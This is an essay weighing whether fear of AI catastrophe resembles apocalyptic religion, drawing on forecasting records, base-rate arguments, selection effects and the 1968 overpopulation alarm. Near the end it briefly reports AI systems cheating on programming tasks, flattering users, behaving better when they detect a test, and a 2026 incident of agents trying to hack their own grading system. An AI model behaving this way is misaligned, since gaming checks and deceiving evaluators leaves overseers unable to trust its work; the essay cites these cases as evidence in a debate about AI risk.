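Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over 18 months. He found that most people had underestimated AI, with superforecasters and the general public furthest behind. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. These are some of the results from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*:

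| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person needs | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
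| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

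The wider economy has changed much less. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by this point, and he found none. Todd has argued for years that powerful AI may come soon, so he had some reason to favor this conclusion, but he also published his own worst forecast, in which he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

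People who accept all these facts still disagree about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), gave a median date of 2040 for AI automating all work. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about whether faster progress in programming and mathematics will carry over to jobs where success is hard to measure and experiments are slow. Mathematics is unusually favourable for AI because a computer can check a proof at once. The record of 2025 and 2026 is good evidence against the prediction that AI would stall, but weaker evidence about how soon AI will run a hospital or a factory.

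### Careers, savings and children

Believers in decisive AI have discussed changing jobs more than any other personal choice. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* suggested work on alignment, on research into which problems matter most, and on helping governments make thoughtful decisions, though it described the practical implications as still uncertain. People who followed this advice resemble the Millerites who shut their shops in 1844. The large difference is that most of the job changers got a salary and useful skills, so they can move to something else if AI turns out to matter less than they thought.

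Some have left good jobs. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and was ready to lose shares worth most of what his family owned rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation note, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his call to slow down a few days later. Coxon may have influenced the timing, though Amodei gave other reasons. Coxon was able to explain his decision publicly, whereas Joseph Rotblat was not when he left Los Alamos.

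A few people have stopped saving for old age. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic, August 2025), Soares said he did not save for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Daniel Ellsberg turned down RAND's pension plan for much the same reason and lived to be 92.

If a 35-year-old woman spends $10,000 a year for ten years instead of saving it, she will have about $334,000 less at 65, assuming a 5% return after inflation. If she changes her mind at 45, she can make up the loss by saving an extra $10,100 a year for the next twenty years. She can therefore mostly reverse the mistake if she notices it early, but much less so at 60. Savings could also become more valuable if AI drives down wages and raises the returns on investments. Not saving is the better choice only if she dies before retirement or if AI makes everyone so rich that her savings no longer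 matter, and she would need to be very confident of one or the other.

Having children is harder to analyse in this way, because a couple who wait for the uncertainty to pass may wait too long. Believers have reached different answers. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has written about becoming the father of twins. Individual stories like these can't be used to judge how common any of these choices is, because magazines are much more likely to feature someone who stops paying into a pension because of AI than someone who shares the belief and keeps paying.

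## Is concern about AI a form of apocalyptic religion?

Critics have often compared concern about AI to apocalyptic religion, and someone who stops paying into a pension because the world may soon end is behaving much as some Millerites did in 1844. Some of these critics belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. One of them wrote a forum essay about a man who says God is coming to earth, maybe in 200 years but maybe in 20. The man says everyone will die unless people have prepared, in which case they will live in heaven on earth and their descendants may fill the galaxy. The essayist thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety had the same form, and gave them almost no weight because people have heard many such claims and all of them have been wrong so far.

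Critics who compare concern about AI to apocalyptic religion may mean that the story has the same shape, that the same feelings lead people to believe it, that the believers behave like a sect, or that the failure of earlier prophecies makes this one unlikely. Only the claim about earlier failures bears directly on whether AI is dangerous, because a forecast can be right even if its plot is familiar and its believers are excitable.

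### A familiar plot

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books about robots and AI. Believers feel alienated from the present world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect to live there in purified bodies. His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped people would escape death by moving their minds into machines. Moravec and Kurzweil trusted evolution, rather than God, to bring the new world.

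In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the sociologist James Hughes found the saved and the damned in Moravec's future too. In that future, people who adopt the technology early may live on among the stars, and those who stay too long on "slow Earth" may be eaten by more advanced minds. Kurzweil himself saw the likeness to religion. His book *The Singularity Is Near*, about the arrival of machines smarter than people, includes a joke picture of him as a street prophet holding a sign with the book's title.

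These parallels are real, but they mostly concern people who look forward to AI. In a later book, excerpted as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, Geraci says that Hollywood disaster films are not properly apocalyptic, because no better world follows the disaster. By that standard, someone who simply expects AI to kill everyone isn't apocalyptic either.

But many people hold both views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would exterminate humanity. They also think a safe superintelligence would be wonderful to have one day. The magazine Arc, in a review that takes their warning seriously, notes that they play down this hope in the book.

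Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to fear as well as hope. The apocalyptic story has six steps: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity may not survive, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to make AI share human values. Thelot concludes from these similarities that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as a sign of ancient anxieties.

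A warning can fit the six steps Thelot describes and still be true. Thelot says the same steps fit a story in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do sometimes hit the earth, and an astronomer who had found one on its way would be right even though the warning fit those steps. If a plot fits true warnings as well as false ones, recognising it doesn't help us tell them apart.

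The apocalyptic story can still lead people into mistakes. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, Hughes argued that millennial habits of mind make people misjudge risks or become fatalistic, and that knowing about these habits helps people separate them from a sound assessment. He noticed, for instance, that most believers in Kurzweil's future described technology as advancing by itself, despite any wars or bans. Sam Altman founded OpenAI on a similar assumption, that nobody could stop AI. The story also has only two endings, paradise and extinction, so people who have absorbed it may neglect outcomes in between, such as AI that leaves everyone alive but gives a few people control of everything.

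### Hope, fear and self-interest

Geraci traces apocalyptic belief to alienation, and death is the most obvious source of it. Hughes cites a related observation by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that most predictions of electronic immortality fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime. Kurzweil's date is 2045, when he would be 97. Wishful thinking is a good explanation for dates like that, but not for the forecasts of people who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and dread it.

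In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson compares AI warnings with Christian talk of the end times, which some believers find reassuring because it puts them on the side of a power capable of such destruction. He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who suspect that some company leaders talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. That may well be true of some chief executives, but it doesn't fit Daniel Kokotajlo, who was ready to lose most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticise OpenAI.

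UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes surveys of more than 3,400 Americans and Canadians. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in the American national sample said the world would end within their lifetime. People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it supported more extreme action against global risks, while those who thought God controlled it were less likely to support prevention. The lead author, Matthew Billet, told DW that people who expect to see the end also regard AI and other risks as more severe. People who are generally inclined to expect the end are therefore probably more worried about AI, although a survey like this can't show which comes first.

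People's motives for worrying about AI don't settle whether the worry is justified. Fear of Hitler drove the physicists of 1939, but they were right that uranium could power a bomb. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that anyone who says people are biased towards panic can be told that people are also biased towards ignoring problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. The quickest way to find out which bias is stronger in this case is to look at the evidence about AI.

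### Is it a sect?

The forum essayist listed some religious habits among effective altruists. They pledge part of their income, many follow special diets, they hold mass gatherings, and they discuss key texts by an acknowledged elite in small groups. Most of this is harmless, and much of it is also true of political parties. Münster and the cattle-killing were so destructive because people obeyed a prophet and could not safely disagree.

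The science writer Adam Becker made a more serious complaint in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation". The political scientist Henry Farrell, reviewing it in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), says that a "monocultural community" formed its ideas about AI years before anyone built the models, then largely captured the public debate. He says its influence reached the White House. He concludes from private conversations that senior people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon, and denied China the most advanced chips mainly for that reason. He adds that the leading companies have a near monopoly on data about what the newest models can do, so outsiders struggle to check what they are told.

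A reply to Becker on dw2blog (2025) accepts that some of the people he criticises show a self-righteous certainty that overrides other people's concerns, but says that he attacks weak imitations of the real arguments about AI. Both points seem fair. Becker and Farrell show that a small group has had great influence, and such a group may be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing, but they don't show that its members obey anyone.

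The people most worried about AI disagree a great deal. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, most researchers who think AI could cause extinction are much less convinced than MIRI that a single system will suddenly overpower everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it ahead of newer groups. MIRI offered "moral clarity", and he replied, in effect, that most people in AI safety, himself included, were uncertain and confused. Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!* compares the quarrel between those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up to a religious schism, but neither side can expel the other.

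Newcomers also face a quieter pressure to agree, because jobs, grants and friendships in this field often come from the same few hundred people, and the arguments are long enough that few people check every step. In the discussion under the forum essay, one participant recommended writing the argument out step by step and marking each step that you accept only because Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, says so. This method, which would have been useful to Miller's followers too, lets people go on believing the argument while knowing what they are taking on trust.

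### A century of technological alarms

The base-rate argument is that the forecast of AI catastrophe is probably wrong because earlier forecasts of catastrophe were. Its best recent defence is Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He dates the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the years just after the First World War. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried about coal running out, but the public took almost no notice. After 1918 nearly every commentator in the West feared that new weapons would end civilisation. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming, and now they fear AI.

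Landau-Taylor thinks these alarms follow a pattern:

1. Specialists describe something that would be fatal if it went far enough. Within its assumptions, the reasoning is usually sound.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two. The careful ones say that this is only a model or a possible scenario.
3. Journalists, activists and novelists spread the picture and drop the qualifications.
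4. After 20 or 30 years people lose interest. Nobody refutes the argument or admits a mistake.

He thinks the weak point in such forecasts is always the step from "possible" to "soon". In his view, forecasters, including those who write about AI, try to justify that step with elaborate calculations whose inputs are little more than guesses.

Landau-Taylor describes well how alarms spread, but several of his examples are not simple failures. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Landau-Taylor counts this as a miss because civilisation survived. Baldwin greatly overestimated the scale of the danger, but he correctly identified its source. Within thirteen years bombers had burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, and parents who had moved their children out of London because of such warnings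 were right to do so.

Pollution is an even worse example for Landau-Taylor's purpose. He says that smog, acid rain and ozone damage are now mostly solved because wealthy countries required industry to install cleaner technology. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, so the clean rivers he mentions are not evidence that earlier complaints about pollution were mistaken.

His examples may also be selective. Alexander objects to arguments of this type because anyone can list groundless fears, and a critic can respond with tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which people should have feared sooner. To show that alarms are usually false, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out, then count how many were false. Alexander doubts that anybody has done this or could.

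Landau-Taylor says people should judge each forecast on its technical merits and insist on a complete argument, which is good advice. He doesn't claim that his history proves AI safe, and his conclusion is much weaker than the forum essayist's.

### Which past cases count?

The two conclusions differ because they depend on different reference classes. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 dates for which somebody predicted the end of the world or something close to it. None of those predictions came true. If something has never happened in 200 tries, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance of it happening next time at 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

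Concern about AI could also be grouped with specialists' warnings about a specific mechanism, such as the bombing of cities or the loss of the ozone layer. Nobody has counted those warnings, so suppose one in five came true on roughly the predicted scale.

Now add some evidence. Suppose that everything people have learned about AI in the past decade is five times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by five. A chance of one in five means odds of 1 to 4, which become 5 to 4, or 56%. The same evidence gives very different answers from different starting points:

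| Reference class | Starting chance | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All end-of-world predictions | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Specialists' warnings about a named mechanism | 20% | 56% |
| Unsure, half the weight on each | 10% | 36% |
| 90% of the weight on end-of-world predictions | 2.4% | 11% |

In this example, the choice of class matters far more than the evidence. In the bottom row, a critic who is 90% sure that AI belongs with the prophecies, and gives the other comparison the remaining 10%, should still end up at 11%. To stay near 2%, the critic has to be almost certain which class is right, and the fact that concern about AI sounds like religion doesn't justify that much certainty.

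Believers shouldn't take much comfort from the example either. I made up the figure of one in five, and it covers disasters of many sizes. Events that kill thousands are much more common than events that kill millions, and none has caused human extinction, so a fair starting chance for extinction must be well below 20%. The factor of five is also open to dispute. The example does at least focus the argument on how strong the evidence about AI is, which people can examine.

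### Why nobody records a correct forecast of extinction

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay that is mostly critical of AI forecasts, points out that extinction would leave no historians. Nobody would be alive to record a correct forecast of extinction alongside the 200 failures on the list.

Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets. Each prophecy of extinction has a 10% chance of coming true on the 500 dangerous planets and no chance on the 500 safe ones. After 20 prophecies, only about 61 of the dangerous planets would still be inhabited (500 × 0.9²⁰), along with all 500 safe ones. Historians on all 561 planets would report that every prophecy had failed. The perfect record of failure that critics cite is therefore also what people on a dangerous planet would see until they went extinct.

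The record has some value as evidence, because 500 of the 561 surviving planets, or 89%, are safe. Philosophers disagree about how far people who know of only one planet can reason this way. Some treat survival as ordinary evidence of safety, and others think it counts for little when nobody could have observed anything else.

This selection effect applies much less to religious prophecies, which make up most of the list. Miller expected the saved to live with Christ on a purified earth, and Nongqawuse's followers expected their grain pits to be full and their dead grandparents to return. If either prophecy had come true, many people would have known, so the selection effect is no reason to discount these failures.

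Failed forecasts of lesser disasters are informative for the same reason. Famines, crashes and wars leave survivors who write about them, so the historical record includes both warnings that proved right and warnings that proved wrong. It can therefore show how reliable a type of forecaster or argument is. The best available test of people who predict an AI catastrophe is likewise their record on smaller predictions, such as the *AI 2027* forecasts of test scores and revenues, which the forecasters have graded themselves.

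### The overpopulation alarm of 1968

Defenders of AI safety usually answer the comparison with religion by saying that their warning comes from specialists and describes a mechanism. The hardest case for them is Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and said it was too late to prevent this. His mechanism was that the population was growing faster than the food supply. Respected institutions made frightening projections too. According to another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic, the United Nations expected in 1960 that there would be 12 billion people by 2050. By 2008 the average projection was nine billion.

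Terrible famines occurred in the 1970s, but nothing on the scale Ehrlich predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than the population grew, and birth rates fell as more girls went to school. Ehrlich, an expert on butterflies, understood what happens to a species that outgrows its food supply, but knew much less about plant breeding or how many children people choose to have. The atomic scientists had made a similar mistake when they moved from physics to world politics.

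The worst consequences came from how people acted on the alarm. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". During the state of emergency that Indira Gandhi declared in 1975, the Indian government carried out about eight million sterilisations in one year, mostly on men. Officials withheld pay, licences and rations from people who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. Botched operations killed more than a thousand people. From 1980 China enforced its one-child policy with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations, and kept the policy for 35 years.

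All this had causes beyond one book. India had run a family-planning programme since the early 1950s, and Gandhi's government was jailing its opponents at the time. But foreign governments and lenders had spent years urging India to bring down its birth rate, and the fear of mass starvation made compulsion look humane. The idea lasted well beyond the 1970s. The same chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book credits the one-child policy with helping to raise Chinese incomes twentyfold, although it also says birth rates were falling quickly in most of the world without coercion.

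Compulsory sterilisation was wrong on the evidence available in 1975, and would have been wrong even if famine had looked likely, because there were other ways to reduce the danger. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations had been funding research on better crops, and a farmer with more wheat is better off whether or not a famine is coming. Voluntary contraception and schools for girls were also worthwhile in either case. Sterilisation was very hard to undo, and officials forced it on people who had never agreed to make that sacrifice because of someone else's forecast.

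### When the stakes seem total

The same temptation exists with AI, because almost any measure seems justified if everyone's life is at stake. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar asks sarcastically, "What’s 10^9 sacrifices when compared to saving 10^58?" The larger number is an estimate of how many people could live in the future. A commenter on another forum post gave a religious equivalent, in which an inquisitor who thinks burning a heretic has a 1% chance of saving the heretic's soul for eternity can use the same arithmetic to justify the burning.

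Yudkowsky and Soares's main proposal raises this problem in practice. They want the nuclear powers to watch AI research closely and to attack any country that breaks the rules. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* objects that this would carry a large risk of nuclear war. Supporters can reply that a clear threat would rarely have to be carried out, and that governments already use force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell also expected a threat to be enough when he wanted to force the Soviet Union into a world confederation. The proposal makes sense only to someone very sure that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and most people who work on AI safety aren't that sure.

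### Has every age thought itself special?

One version of the base-rate argument says that if people in most eras have wrongly felt that they were living at a decisive time, whatever the cause, we should distrust that feeling in ourselves. In an online discussion of this argument, one effective altruist doubted the premise. This participant suggested that for most of history people thought, correctly, that they lived in an unchanging or cyclical world that nobody could do much about. The participant admitted having no quotations or statistics to support this, and wanted to know what share of people before about 1500 thought their time was special.

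Somebody answered that there had often been a fair number of groups expecting the millennium, but that belief in steady progress was new and had appeared together with actual progress. On this view, the question is whether people expect an AI boom for the kind of reasons that draw people into sects or the kind that persuade scholars. Neither participant had figures for earlier centuries, and as far as I know nobody does. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of technological doom before 1914, which gives the sceptical participant some support. The modern survey gives the other side some support, because a third of Americans is a large share.

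Cold Button Issues' *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* uses a different reference class, people who deliberately tried to improve the distant future. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to earn interest for 200 years. Boston's fund grew to $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2 million, and most of the money went to a private college, a trivial result compared with everything else he did. Communists accepted enormous suffering for a future utopia and killed perhaps 100 million people. Charitable foundations designed to last forever tend to drift away from their founders' aims. Cold Button Issues concludes that people who helped their descendants were mostly trying to help their contemporaries or their children.

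Commenters disputed nearly every example:

- Communists expected benefits within a generation or two, as did the people who campaigned to end slavery or extend the vote.
- Lincoln said that abolishing slavery by constitutional amendment would settle the fate of "unborn millions", and Kennedy wanted "peace for all time". Both did rather well.
- Supporters of very long-lived foundations already expect at least 90% of them to achieve almost nothing, and hope that a rare success will pay for the rest. Another commenter found it suspicious that every failure could fit this theory.
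- Nobody had tried to find a representative sample, so neither the post nor its critics could say anything reliable about a base rate.

The point about sampling is the strongest. Cold Button Issues, who wrote the post, more or less accepted it and promised to return to the subject with a better collection of examples. The post also has less bearing on concern about AI than its title suggests. If the forecasters are right about the next few years, AI threatens people who are already alive, and one can object to that without caring about the distant future. Cold Button Issues concedes this and would keep working on AI for the sake of the present generation and the next few.

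### What could prove the forecasters wrong?

The most damaging form of the comparison is about method. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's approach is closer to theology than to science. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company and so have an interest in saying this, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares think training will leave AI with goals nobody intended, just as natural selection left people with a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can shape a brain only through genes, while training adjusts every connection in an AI model directly, which gives developers much finer control. They also think that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as cheating on programming tasks or flattering users, looks human rather than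 alien. Their main complaint is that the theory predicts disaster only after AI has become too powerful to stop, and that until then bad behaviour is taken as evidence for the theory while good behaviour is discounted because the AI might be pretending.

I think they are right that nobody should accept a theory on those terms. Defenders can partly answer that the opposite forecast has the same weakness, because nobody can test in advance the claim that far more powerful AI will stay safe. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix problems gradually, as happened with cars and aeroplanes, but that works only if every early failure is recoverable.

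Both sides also make smaller claims that people can test now, which makes them unlike Miller. Researchers can find out whether a model cheats, hides its reasoning or behaves better when it detects a test, whereas no experiment in 1840 could have shown whether the sanctuary was the earth. Prophets had no evidence like the 2026 incident in which AI agents tried to hack their own grading system. That incident supports a fear of losing control of AI systems more than it supports the claim that everyone will die. Barnett and colleagues had already accepted that AI systems would sometimes cheat on their tasks.

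*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* sets a higher standard by comparing AI researchers with climate scientists. All 17 of the climate models it cites from 1970 to 2000 correctly projected warming, and ten got the rate about right. AI researchers, by contrast, spent decades promising too much. A British government report described their disappointment in 1973, and an $850 million Japanese project ended in failure in 1992. This criticism was fair for most of the field's history, but in 2025 and 2026 most forecasters expected too little of AI. The comparison still has some force, because nobody can check a theory of AI catastrophe against a series of small catastrophes, the way climate scientists can check their theory against the warming that has already happened.

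Experts outside the movement are divided. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, began warning about extinction in 2023. The computer scientist Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. This disagreement doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, but Miller's prediction never divided outside experts in this way. People who did not read the Bible as he did had no reason to think he might be right.

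Johnson points out that religious and AI warnings are both usually conditional, since God may spare those who repent and AI may spare those who align it. The Xhosa also thought the outcome depended on them. Defenders of AI concern therefore oversimplify when they say, as they often do, that people can prevent an AI disaster but are helpless before a prophesied one. The difference is that outsiders can check whether actions meant to prevent an AI disaster work. An evaluator can test whether a new training method makes a model more honest, but no one could test whether killing another cow would bring the dead closer to returning.

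The likeness is closer on dates. Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky refuses to give any, and that *AI 2027* added a note saying its team's median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. He regards such caveats as a way of never being publicly wrong. This is unfair to the *AI 2027* group, which has published probabilities that anyone can score. If 2030 comes without a superhuman AI researcher, and companies haven't deliberately slowed down, its members ought to lose confidence in their method as well as move the date. The criticism is fairer to Yudkowsky, because refusing to guess may be honest, but it leaves everyone else unable to tell when enough time has passed to call him wrong. In practice the public will probably decide by losing patience. Popular fear of AI took off in 2022, so if it lasts 20 or 30 years like the others, it will fade between 2042 and 2052, whether or not the danger has passed.
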